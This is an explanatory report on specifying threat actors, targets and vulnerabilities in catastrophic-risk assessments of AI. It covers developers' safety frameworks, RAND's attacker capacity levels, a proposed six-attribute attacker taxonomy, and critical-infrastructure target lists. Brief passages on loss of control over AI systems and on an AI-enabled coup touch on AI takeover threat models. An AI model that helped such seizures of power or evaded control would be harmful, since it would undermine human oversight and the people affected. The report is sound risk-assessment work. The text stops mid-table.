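# How catastrophic-risk assessments of AI should specify threat actors, targets and vulnerabilities

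## What it means to specify a threat

In a catastrophic-risk assessment of artificial intelligence (AI), assessors judge whether an AI system could contribute to mass casualties or very large economic loss. A threat specification states who might do the harm (the actor), their intent and access to AI, whom they might harm (the target), and what weakness they might exploit (the vulnerability). It also states the harm, the baseline, the time frame, and the assessor's confidence.

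*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed how developers prepare to release their most capable models and found that they routinely left assumptions about attackers implicit, inconsistent or ungrounded. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker they assume before testing starts, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. The proposal comes from a master's project based on a literature review and still needs to be tested.

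### Who writes assessments, and for which decisions

AI developers write many catastrophic-risk assessments, usually under a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. The first frameworks appeared in late 2023, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The frameworks set "if-then" rules, under which a company adds safeguards or holds a model back if the model crosses a capability threshold. Outside researchers and subject specialists do part of the underlying threat modelling, which traces how particular actors could use a model to cause harm.

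Other assessments are written for governments. More than 100 independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for policymakers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviews risks and assesses how ready 24 countries are to manage them. Research institutes contribute methods as well as findings.

This work informs decisions about release, safeguards, defence spending and regulation. Release decisions are hardest to get right for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anybody can download, because the developer cannot take them back. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models after they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Defence spending is the responsibility of the hospitals, utilities and ministries that would have to withstand an attack. For regulation, *The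 Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches an arrangement in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

Whether to release a model depends on how much the model adds to the danger. A hospital deciding how much to spend on backup systems needs to know its own weaknesses instead, and the money may be well spent whichever model attackers use, or even if they use none.

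### The terms

A threat actor is the person, group, state or AI system whose actions would cause the harm. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) uses the narrower word "adversary" for people and organisations, and notes that an adversary may have the intent to do harm without the capability. A group that would like to attack hospitals is therefore a threat only if it is also able to. The target is the system, organisation or population that the actor would attack or harm, and the vector is the type of attack the actor would use, such as extortion by locking an organisation out of its own files.

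A scenario is one path from a named actor to a stated harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) treats it as a chronological series of events. The order matters because an attacker can reach some weaknesses only after exploiting others. Developers' scenarios can cover less than the whole path. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes scenarios by the tasks an actor would give a model, the capabilities involved and the tools used alongside it, while acknowledging that many elements of the route to catastrophe lie outside the model.

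A vulnerability is a weakness in the target or its surroundings that lets the harm occur. NIST includes poor communication within an agency and dependence on particular suppliers, so a vulnerability need not be a software flaw. DHS also expresses vulnerability as the probability that an attempted attack succeeds. In the DHS lexicon's example, staff fail to stop an attack 10% of the time, and security equipment then fails 30% of the time, so 3% of attempts succeed (0.1 × 0.3).

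The same example shows the difference between baseline, uplift and marginal risk, which are easy to confuse. The baseline is the situation without the AI system under assessment, in which 3% of attempts succeed. Suppose the system helps attackers defeat the equipment 60% of the time, so that 6% of attempts succeed. Uplift is the improvement the system gives an actor over the baseline, here three percentage points. Marginal risk is the risk the system adds to the baseline, and calculating it also requires the number of attempts and the harm from each success. With 100 attempts a year, the system adds three successful attacks. If it also attracts new attackers and attempts double to 200, successes rise from three to twelve, so it adds nine. A test of the model's abilities would not measure the increase in attempts. Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, and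 argue that analyses based on these scores often miss how attackers behave and which targets they choose.

The word "vulnerability" has several meanings. Zhang uses it for flaws that outsiders find in developers' products in return for a bounty, and the World Internet Conference uses it for weaknesses that testers look for in AI models and systems. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* it also covers flaws in ordinary software, and an AI agent found 77% of these in one competition. All these uses are correct, since an AI product is an information system and can have weaknesses like any other. But a flaw in a model's refusals, filters or monitoring should have a separate name, such as "safeguard weakness", because a different party has to repair it. A hospital has to replace its own old computers but depends on the developer to retrain a model. Even after the developer fixes the safeguard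 weakness, the hospital is as exposed as before to anyone who attacks by other means.

### Misuse and failure

An AI system can cause harm through misuse, when a person deliberately uses it to do harm, or through failure, when it does harm that no person intended. A failure may involve no human adversary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats malicious use and malfunctions as separate classes of risk, and includes loss of control over AI systems among the malfunctions. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids "threat modelling" as a general term because the phrase implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one.

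Unlike faulty components, adversaries respond to defences. DHS calls this threat shifting and gives the example of drug dealers who move a few blocks away when police occupy a street corner. Chin's remedies for intentional harm include customer identity checks and detection of malicious use, while those for unintentional harm include better accountability and analysis of past failures.

The damage alone may not show whether the cause was an attack or a failure. NIST gives the example of a server going offline, which could result from an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. A specification of an AI failure lists the AI system as the actor and "none" or "unknown" as the intent. Access then means the permissions the operator gave the system.

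### One sentence, eight fields

The sentence "AI could help criminals attack hospitals" fits almost any model and almost any hospital, and no observation could show it to be false. The invented entries below turn it into a specification one field at a time.

The actor is an extortion group of about ten people who have broken into company networks before and buy most of their tools from others. This excludes intelligence services, resentful employees and lone beginners. It also settles whom a developer should recruit for a test, namely people of about this skill, some with the model and some without. (Zhang would divide the entry into six attributes, from technical sophistication to time horizon.)

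The group's intent is to collect a ransom, which rules out attacks designed to kill as many people as possible. A government deciding whether to restrict ransom payments needs to know this, because restrictions might discourage a group that wants money but would not deter one that wants to kill people. The government should also expect that the group may switch to other targets, such as schools, if hospitals stop paying.

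The group gets access to AI through an ordinary paid account with a model that runs on the developer's own computers, with safeguards in force. This excludes stolen and open-weight models. The developer decides how closely to check and monitor accounts. If the group had downloaded the model instead, the developer could not check or monitor it, and its only decision would have been whether to publish the weights.

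The target is a network of six regional hospitals that share one system for patient records. This excludes insurers, drug manufacturers and big university hospitals with their own security teams, and it lets a health ministry see where it would have to spend money on defence.

These hospitals run outdated software and have never rehearsed working without it. Both conditions resemble ones that NIST lists as making harm more likely once an attack has begun. The vulnerability field lists only weaknesses that the network has, so managers can use it to choose between replacing the software and rehearsing its loss. They could start the rehearsals sooner.

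For the harm entry, suppose emergency departments turn patients away for two weeks and about ten people die because treatment came too late. This entry rules out a mere theft of records. It also determines whether the scenario belongs in a catastrophic-risk assessment, and on this point the original sentence is misleading. The UK's National Risk Register, as the Frontier Model Forum reports it, reserves "catastrophic" for more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. An attack on six hospitals falls far short of that threshold. To reach it, the assessor would have to name a target that hundreds of hospitals depend on, perhaps a single software supplier, and then ask again whether ten people with bought tools could carry out the attack.

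Criminals extorted hospitals before chatbots existed, so the baseline field has to record what this group could already do without the new model. This keeps the assessor from attributing all of an existing crime to the model, and it affects the decision about whether to release it. The date of the baseline also matters. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Microsoft compares a model with the tools available now, including open-weight models. The same model could show a large uplift by the first method and almost none by the second.

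The time frame is twelve months from release, and confidence is low because nobody has run a trial with people like these. NIST ties every estimate of likelihood to a period, such as the next six months or the next year, and warns that any assessment is valid only for a limited time. Specifying the time frame excludes claims about models that do not exist yet and lets the developer know when to repeat the assessment.

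Managers can still make a decision when confidence is low. DHS describes break-even analysis, which calculates how likely an attack would have to be for a precaution to repay its cost. Suppose rehearsing offline work costs the network $2 million a year and would avert a $40 million loss in a successful attack. The precaution pays for itself if the yearly chance of such an attack is above 5% (2 ÷ 40), so the managers only need to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure.

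### When a statement is actionable

A statement about a threat is actionable if it specifies who can respond, what they can do, and what observation would change the judgement. "AI could help criminals attack hospitals" specifies none of these. The filled-in version supports at least two actionable statements. The network's managers can rehearse working offline for two weeks, and the estimate of harm would fall if the emergency departments stayed open during the rehearsal. The developer can tighten its account checks, and if groups with the model did no better in a trial than groups without it, that would be evidence against the claim that the model makes attackers more capable.

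How much a null result should count is open to dispute. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Montreal institute Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026, in remarks that Zhang quotes, that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, a null result should change the judgement less than a positive one, and whoever writes the specification should state this in its confidence entry. Observations from real attacks may also go unreported. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

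The test also limits how much detail to include. Adding the group's nationality and its favourite messaging service would make the scenario feel more real, but these details belong in the specification only if they would change what the hospital, the developer or the police would do.

### Overstatement and understatement

An assessment overstates a risk when it puts the probability, the size of the harm or the AI system's contribution higher than the evidence warrants, and understates it when it puts any of them too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both errors as part of an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may choose useless or harmful measures, and those who wait for proof may leave people unprotected.

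An assessor who assumes that every group with a motive will attempt an attack overstates the probability. Counting only the attacked hospital's patients understates the harm if neighbouring hospitals also fill up and turn people away. Assessors can also misjudge how much the system contributes. They overstate its contribution when they attribute all extortion of hospitals to AI because some of the criminals use it. They can understate it when the baseline moves with each release, a problem the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If each of five successive models added one successful attack a year compared with the model before it, five separate assessments would each report a negligible change, but hospitals would face five more attacks a year than before the first model.

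## How safety frameworks describe attackers, and scales for doing so

Many of the capability thresholds in safety frameworks mention the kind of person a model might help. Zhang read the frameworks of twelve developers as they stood on 21 April 2026 and copied out every phrase describing someone who might misuse a model for a cyberattack or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The frameworks of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia had none. Most of the others had a few words about skill or resources, and only one came close to a profile that a tester could use.

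The 2024 policy from Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programmers, describes an attacker who has the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, works for three months with a $1 million computing budget, and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. This tells a tester whom to recruit, how long they should work and how much computing they need. The profile is still vague about the target, since "critical infrastructure" could mean a village water plant or a national grid. By contrast, Google DeepMind writes only of "well-resourced state actors", and Meta only of a "group with extensive resources". One tester could take "well-resourced" to mean $1 million and another $1 billion, and both could claim to have followed the policy.

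Skill labels vary just as much. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a "basic" technical background, while Microsoft uses education in the same subjects as an example of a "medium-skilled" actor. If both companies tested their models with the same group of biology graduates, Anthropic would be studying its least skilled attacker and Microsoft its mid-level one. Amazon's phrase for a CBRN attacker, "a non-subject matter expert", covers everyone from a school-leaver to a professor of an unrelated subject. Coverage also varies by type of threat. Anthropic's policies contain five descriptions of people who might seek CBRN weapons but none of a cyber attacker.

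Several of these companies also promise realistic tests. OpenAI wants to approximate the upper end of what attackers could get out of a model, and Meta wants to model "competent, incentivized adversaries". Zhang objects that nobody can check such a promise until the company describes the attacker. For example, the attacker's time and money determine whether a tester should allow a model five attempts at a task or a hundred. Among developers of open-weight models, MiniMax and DeepSeek have largely not made such disclosures, although they cannot recall a model once they release it.

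Vagueness about attackers is part of a wider pattern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research organisation SaferAI, rated twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 16% for "risk identification", which includes risk modelling, or working out how a risk would turn into harm. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 47% there, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science. SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. It scored what companies had written down, and they may do more in practice than their frameworks promise. The ratings date from 2025, and Anthropic and Meta both issued new versions of their frameworks in April 2026.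 Anthropic's new version, 3.1, is the one listed in *Published company policies*, an index by the research nonprofit METR.

### Thresholds that depend on the attacker

Developers often pair a kind of attacker with a kind of weapon. The Frontier Model Forum gives two typical pairings: people of low or moderate skill with known chemical weapons, and highly skilled people with novel biological ones. Anthropic's policy follows this pattern, pairing known weapons with people who have basic technical backgrounds, and novel weapons with stronger groups, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams".

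How a framework pairs attackers with weapons determines what counts as evidence. Showing that a model helps beginners follow published methods is relevant to the threshold for known weapons, but it reveals little about how much the model would help an experienced team. Uplift is also easier to test for beginners, because researchers can recruit undergraduates for a trial but are unlikely to be able to recruit scientists from a state weapons programme.

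Anthropic ran into this difficulty in February 2026. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document released with the model, it wrote that it could not confidently rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It added that clearly ruling out its next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. According to Zhang, the specialists who probed the model saw it as a "force multiplier" for research, but one that could not produce truly novel insights. Whether such a model crosses a threshold for novel weapons depends on how much speed matters to the attacker. A state programme that can wait ten years may gain little from working twice as fast, but a small team that expects arrest within months might finish only because of the extra speed. The phrase "moderately-resourced state programs" describes an attacker's money and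 expertise but not its deadline.

### RAND's five levels of operation

Google DeepMind's framework refers to an outside scale in one passage, where the company argues that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most from a model's help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be as capable of stealing the model as "RAND OC3 groups". This distinguishes attackers who misuse a model from those who steal it, which are easy to confuse.

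The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how developers can keep thieves from copying their models. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for the study. The scale has five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, which combine an attacker's staff, money, time and existing advantages. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reproduced the definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* and applied them to the theft of research ideas.

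| Level | People | Budget for the operation | Time | Existing advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise in information security | Up to $1,000 | Several days | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Personal cyber infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Several months | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
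| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | Up to $10 million | A year | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | Years | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND rates operations rather than attackers because the same people can run very different operations. An experienced hacker who sends one attack to everybody is running an OC1 operation. A capable group runs an OC2 operation when it cares little about the target. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for their few highest priorities. An assessor who knows that a state could attack a hospital must therefore also judge how much the state wants to before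 assigning a level. If the ten-person extortion group that threatened the six regional hospitals spends months and most of $1 million on that network, it is running an OC3 operation. If it attacks whichever hospital is easy, the operation is closer to OC2, and cheaper defences may be enough.

The steps between levels are uneven. The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. A claim that a model "lifts attackers by one level" could therefore describe very different amounts of help, depending on the starting level. RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum, not as separate groups of people.

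The budgets also exclude what attackers already own. RAND points out that a state with established tools pays far less for its next attack than it would to develop those tools from scratch. An assessor who compared the full market price of an attack with the budget in the table would wrongly conclude that some attackers could not afford it.

Each level also includes all the capacities of the levels below it, but real attackers may not fit this pattern. For example, Magic's undergraduate works alone, as in OC1 or OC2, but has the money and time of OC3. RAND acknowledges that it combines several qualities in one scale, and advises readers to choose the closest level and adjust for the differences.

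RAND's experts agreed less about what attackers at the top of the scale, OC4 and OC5, could do than about OC1 to OC3. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public, so a count of public incidents would understate these attackers' abilities.

The attacker's level hardly matters for some weaknesses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about 44 ways of stealing research ideas, and the experts judged several feasible even for an OC1 attacker, including ones that involve misconfigured systems or former employees. These succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes, so a company with such weaknesses would gain little from working out whether its likely attacker is OC2 or OC4.

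A level also cannot show whether AI lets attackers do something new or do the same thing more often. Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024), a matrix from an AI security company, separates the two. It lists six kinds of actor, including a person without technical skill, a state and an AI model acting by itself, and describes how a model might increase each one's expertise or scale. For a cybercrime organisation, greater expertise would mean breaking into well-defended targets, and greater scale would mean sending individually tailored phishing messages in bulk. If only scale increased, every operation could remain at OC3 while the number of victims multiplied. The matrix also has a column for tools made for other people, which complicate any profile because a skilled programmer may build a tool that thousands of unskilled customers use.

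### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang would describe an attacker by six separate ratings instead of one level. The taxonomy has 29 tiers in all.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI (S1 to S5) | Uses existing interfaces; runs own models; builds tools and workflows around models; alters model weights; makes breakthroughs |
| Prior domain knowledge (P1 to P5) | None relevant; knows concepts and follows protocols; has some specific expertise and can plan; works and troubleshoots independently; innovates from mastery |
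| Organisational capacity (C1 to C5) | One person or a cluster of two to four; about four to twelve with an informal leader; twelve to thirty with defined roles; thirty to 100 under central command; 100 or more with institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure (I1 to I4) | Public resources; restricted or institutional access; self-controlled, purpose-built facilities; large, sustained facilities |
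| Financial capacity (F1 to F5) | Under $1,000; $1,000 to $50,000; $50,000 to $1 million; $1 million to $10 million; over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T1 to T5) | Under a day; a day to a week; a week to a month; one to six months; over six months |

Infrastructure covers what attackers can already use, and financial capacity covers what they could buy. The undergraduate attacker Magic describes is easier to place on this scale than on RAND's, because an attacker can be rated low on organisational capacity and still have a large budget.

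The tiers for domain knowledge come from theories of how people acquire skills, including practical know-how that they cannot learn from written instructions. The tiers for organisation draw on a study of 254 cases in the Global Terrorism Database. Zhang based the tiers for money and time on records of what attackers had spent and how long they had taken.

The main source on funding is a 2015 study by Oftedal of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Nearly all cost less than $50,000, the top of the second tier. The higher tiers are based on single cases: in 2026 dollars, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000, and the sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. Assuming that terrorists in general have Aum's budget would greatly overstate how many of them could attempt such a programme, but treating $50,000 as a ceiling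 would be just as wrong, because it would rule out Aum. Zhang describes the top tier as preliminary.

These sums also measure different things. The European figures are for individual plots, Aum's is for a whole weapons programme, and the $6 million for the extortion group Conti is a year's spending on salaries, tools and services. RAND avoids this problem by specifying the budget for one operation. Zhang's tiers would be easier to apply if they did the same.

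Zhang takes data on planning time from the American Terrorism Study, which covers 1,360 cases from 1980 to 2016. Only 272 (20%) had usable information about timing. About 5% of these took less than a day to plan, and 98% took less than three years. Zhang says the middle half took between 20 and 95 days, but the quartiles given in the same passage are 20, 95 and 285 days. If the quartiles are right, the middle half took between 20 and 285 days, and half of the 272 plots took more than three months.

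The correction matters for tests because a trial lasting a few weeks would represent only the faster plots. It also shows that the tiers are coarse for slow plots. Three of the five tiers cover the first month, while every plot in the slowest quarter falls into the open-ended top tier. Zhang chose the short tiers because AI may shorten attacks to days or hours.

For cyberattacks, Zhang uses data from the security firm Mandiant on how long intruders stay inside a network before anyone detects them. The median in 2025 was 14 days. About 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less, and about 12% lasted more than six months. These figures leave out the attackers' preparations and stop at detection, so they partly reflect how quickly defenders detect intrusions. Faster detection would make attackers appear less patient even if their behavior stayed the same. Zhang accepts that the two sources cover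 different phases of an attack and treats both as rough proxies.

### A graduate researcher, and a test to match

One of Zhang's worked examples is a radicalised person with graduate training in microbiology. This person works alone, can use a shared university laboratory, has little money and has pursued the plan for several months. Zhang rates this person S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4. The main strengths are prior knowledge and patience, and the main weaknesses are lack of money and limited skill with AI.

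Two tests that a developer worried about biological weapons might start with do not fit this person: asking a model questions about biology, and comparing second-year undergraduates with and without the model. This person already knows most of what the undergraduates would have to learn, so the model is more likely to help as a collaborator that plans work and solves practical problems. Zhang would therefore recruit people with doctorates or postdoctoral experience and give them planning tasks in which the model acts as an agent, carrying out several steps by itself.

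Other parts of the profile affect the test too. The tester can supply the steps that the researcher could complete unaided, so that failing one of them does not hide useful help on later steps. The equipment should match that of a shared university laboratory, and the tester should explain this choice. Participants also need time to get used to the test environment before the measurements are very informative.

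An attacker with this financial rating may be too poor to equip a laboratory but can still afford to ask a model the same question thousands of times. Zhang cites a price of $3 per million output tokens (the fragments of words that a model generates) for the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in April 2026. At that price, $1,000 would buy about 330 million tokens, ignoring the cost of input. The UK AI Security Institute has found that larger token budgets are associated with higher success rates on cyber tasks, so a tester who assumed that an attacker with little money would make few attempts could underestimate what that attacker might get from the model.

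Zhang's other example is a criminal group of five with more money and more skill with AI than the microbiologist, less knowledge of its targets, and only a few days to spend. Zhang recommends several linked test sessions for this group, to measure whether the model speeds up research on a target and lowers the expertise an attack requires. The phrase "moderately capable actors" would fit both the group and the microbiologist, so a tester relying on it would have no reason to treat them differently.

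Zhang wants developers to publish such profiles in their frameworks and to show in each system card how the tests matched them. Outside auditors would check both documents, and a public registry would record the profiles before anyone knew the results. These steps would prevent a company from deciding, after a worrying result, that it had tested the wrong attacker.

### Would independent raters agree?

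The registry would work only if different people gave the same attacker the same ratings, and Zhang's examples raise doubts about this. The microbiologist has "minimal experience with AI systems beyond the basic consumer interfaces", which fits S1, but Zhang rates the microbiologist S2, which means running and controlling one's own models.

A difference of one tier between attackers would change the test. An S1 attacker uses a commercial service, where the developer's filters and monitoring apply, so the tester should leave these safeguards on. An S2 attacker could download an open-weight model and run it where the developer can't monitor it, so the test should use a model without these safeguards.

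The criminal group's ratings have similar problems. Zhang describes the group's fluency with AI as "intermediate", which is the name of tier S2, but rates it S3. Zhang also rates the group's infrastructure I3, a tier reserved for attackers who own and control their infrastructure, although the group rents its own. Across the two examples, at least three of the twelve ratings fit the definitions poorly. A fourth is debatable, because a trained microbiologist who can run experiments without help might deserve P4 instead of P3.

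Some boundaries also overlap, although Zhang says they do not. A cell of four people could be C1 or C2, and a budget of exactly $1 million, such as Magic's, could be F3 or F4. Clearer wording would fix these overlaps. Skill and knowledge are harder to classify, because raters have to judge from a short description how much a person can do.

Zhang reports no trial with independent raters. The taxonomy passed a standard list of checks for such schemes, but Zhang did the checks alone. If two raters chose the same tier 80% of the time on each of the six attributes, independently of the others, they would agree on all six only 26% of the time (0.8 to the sixth power). There are 12,500 possible profiles (five attributes have five tiers and one has four), so the same attacker could appear in several places in a registry sorted by complete profile.

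Zhang's argument for a common scale also suggests that such a scale may not be enough. Six agencies rated companies on environmental and social conduct, and the correlations between their scores ranged from only 0.38 to 0.71. Differences in which attributes they chose accounted for 38% of the divergence, so a shared list of attributes would have left the other 62%.

Researchers could test the scale without much difficulty by having a dozen specialists in terrorism, biology and cybersecurity independently rate the same twenty written descriptions of attackers, then comparing the ratings. The specialists would probably agree well on money, time and headcount where the descriptions gave figures, and less well on skill with AI. But the frameworks seldom give figures, so they would have to guess at money, time and headcount, where the scale should be most reliable. Zhang allows ranges, such as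 T1 to T3 for anyone who needs up to a month. Ranges would increase agreement and better reflect the raters' uncertainty, but they would make the profiles less precise.

### What the ratings leave out

None of the six attributes covers intent. Zhang calls the microbiologist "ideologically committed", but a colleague with the same training, laboratory and savings who wishes nobody any harm would receive almost the same ratings. The omission is deliberate, because Zhang set out to classify capacities, and it misleads only readers who take a high rating to mean a high risk. STIX, a standard vocabulary that security teams use to exchange information about cyberattacks, comes closer to describing intent with types such as "criminal" and "terrorist", though these don't specify whether a criminal would accept causing deaths to obtain a ransom.

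The number of such attackers is also missing, and it can matter more than any rating. RAND's feasibility scores estimate whether a single operation would succeed, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, one attempt will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success in fifty independent attempts is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). A framework that covers only the most capable attacker could therefore miss the larger danger from many weak ones. Multiplying by everyone who fits the profile would overstate the risk just as badly, because universities train many microbiologists and very few of them want to kill people.

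Zhang's ratings cover access to the AI only indirectly, through technical sophistication. An S2 attacker can run a model, but the rating does not show which models are available to download. This gap matters little to developers of open-weight models, Zhang's main audience. But a company that keeps its model on its own computers needs a separate entry for access, like the one in the hospital specification, to record whether the attacker has an ordinary account, a vetted account with fewer restrictions, or a stolen copy.

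### Insiders and governments

None of the phrases that Zhang collected names a developer's own employees or executives, although a senior researcher may be able to use a model before its safeguards are in place. Zhang looked only at passages about misuse for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, so the frameworks may mention insiders elsewhere, for example under security.

The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. RAND put insiders in the same category as criminal groups, OC3, because defending against either takes a comparable investment, but the measures needed only partly overlap. A company prepared for a group of ten outside hackers may therefore have done little to protect itself from a resentful employee. Zhang's scale has a related weakness. Its tier I2 covers restricted access of any kind, so a student with a laboratory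 key and an engineer with a copy of an unreleased model get the same infrastructure rating.

Some insiders do harm without meaning to. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were most worried about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal a valuable technique in casual conversation or a conference talk. In such cases, the threat actor is whoever was listening for the technique, and the specification should record the employee's lack of discretion as a vulnerability. The company can reduce this vulnerability by limiting how many people know the whole technique.

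When the frameworks mention governments, they usually mean a rival state or a foreign weapons programme. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers likewise assumes that a foreign country is trying to steal a model in secret. But the developer's own government can also be a threat. RAND warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect models in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets within their own borders. No OC level describes the danger from a government that can lawfully order a company to hand over a model, because that government does not need to attack the company.

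The hardest case for these scales is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI systems to seize power or keep it illegally. The group might consist of a president and a few generals, or of executives at an AI company. Coup plotters have usually needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people could refuse. If AI systems did that work, the plotters could manage with far fewer helpers. Zhang's scale would give them the lowest rating for organisational capacity, because it treats a larger staff as a greater capacity for harm. A useful specification would instead list which systems the group controls, who else has to approve their use, and which court, legislature or board could still withdraw that control.

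## Targets and vulnerabilities in sector assessments and vulnerability records

A ten-person extortion group could shut down some hospitals but not others, so an assessor can learn little from the group's staff and budget without a description of the target. Governments have long kept lists of likely targets, and security teams keep detailed records of software flaws. Both help an assessor, although officials and engineers designed them for other decisions, such as which department should supervise a dam or which software update to install first.

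### Sector, function, defences and spread

The most common way to classify a target is by sector. US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets whose loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists the 16 sectors that federal policy designates as critical infrastructure: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government facilities, health care, information technology, nuclear facilities, transport, and water. The UK has traditionally listed 13 sectors. Its list includes space but has no separate entries for dams, information technology, commercial facilities or critical manufacturing. In September 2024,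 the UK government also designated data centres as critical.

A sector label shows which department has to act, but not which targets within the sector matter. Early US attempts to list those targets went badly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and came to include petting zoos as well as nuclear power plants. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations individually. Officials later set thresholds for deaths, economic loss, length of evacuation and effects on national security, and by May 2021 the list of priority assets had 1,404 entries, 88 of them in the top tier. Many of the officials and companies that used the list still told auditors that it was of little use. One objection was that an attack on many small assets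 at once can do national damage even if no single asset reaches a threshold, which applies directly to AI.

Classifying targets by function starts from the service instead of the building. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, drew up 55 "national critical functions", such as generating electricity and providing medical care. For the six regional hospitals, the function is emergency care. If the hospitals fail but neighbouring ones can take the ambulances, the region keeps its emergency care, and the assessor should enter a smaller harm. *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Collins, 2026) describes how CISA now asks operators to plan in this way by identifying their critical customers and services, working out which control equipment these depend on, and preparing to run that equipment while cut off from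 suppliers and office networks.

Two targets with the same function can have very different defences. In August 2026, CISA published the results of simulated attacks on two infrastructure organisations that had asked for them. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that at one organisation, the testers broke into several workstations and moved on to other systems without the security team noticing. At the other, the security team caught and isolated the first intrusion, and the testers could continue only by assuming that they had already got in. RAND's 2024 study rates defences on five security levels that mirror its operational capacity (OC) levels. A system at security level 3 would probably withstand an OC3 operation.

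How far a failure spreads depends on who relies on the target. A 2024 presidential directive told CISA to identify "systemically important entities", organisations whose disruption could cause cascading harm across the nation. Size is easier to look up, but a size threshold alone would miss a supplier with forty employees that provides the software for hundreds of hospitals. A rule on reporting cyber incidents that DHS proposed the same year uses thresholds for staff or revenue, on the grounds that attackers are more likely to choose larger organisations and would do more damage there. It also includes special rules for some sectors, which can cover organisations below the threshold.

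### A small utility and a large one

Suppose one water utility serves 2,000 people and another serves two million. The small one has a single technician, who logs in from home with a password that a contractor also knows. The large one has a security team on duty all night and keeps its pump controls separate from its office network. Suppose also that an OC2 operation, meaning one professional with up to $10,000, would succeed 30% of the time against the small utility and 0.1% of the time against the large one. Each attempt would then cut off an average of 600 people at the small utility (0.3 × 2,000) and 2,000 at the large one (0.001 × 2,000,000).

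The averages are fairly close, but the two utilities need different protection. The small one could change its password in an afternoon, and lorries could bring bottled water to everyone it serves. Lorries could not supply the large utility's two million people, and hospitals and fire services in its area would also lose water. The large utility's managers have to prepare for OC4 operations, which the small utility could not afford to resist.

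If 500 small utilities used the same remote-access software, one flaw in it would expose a million people. An attacker who automated the work might reach many of the utilities before anyone installed a fix. The shared software might therefore belong in a catastrophic-risk assessment, although a small utility alone never would. An assessor who wrote only "critical infrastructure" could mean any of these cases.

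### What the US sector assessments left out

An October 2023 executive order gave nine federal agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in the sectors they oversee. They submitted 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for elections. GAO checked them for six activities it drew from federal guidance.

| Activity | Assessments that fully addressed it | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 partly |
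| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks, including threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
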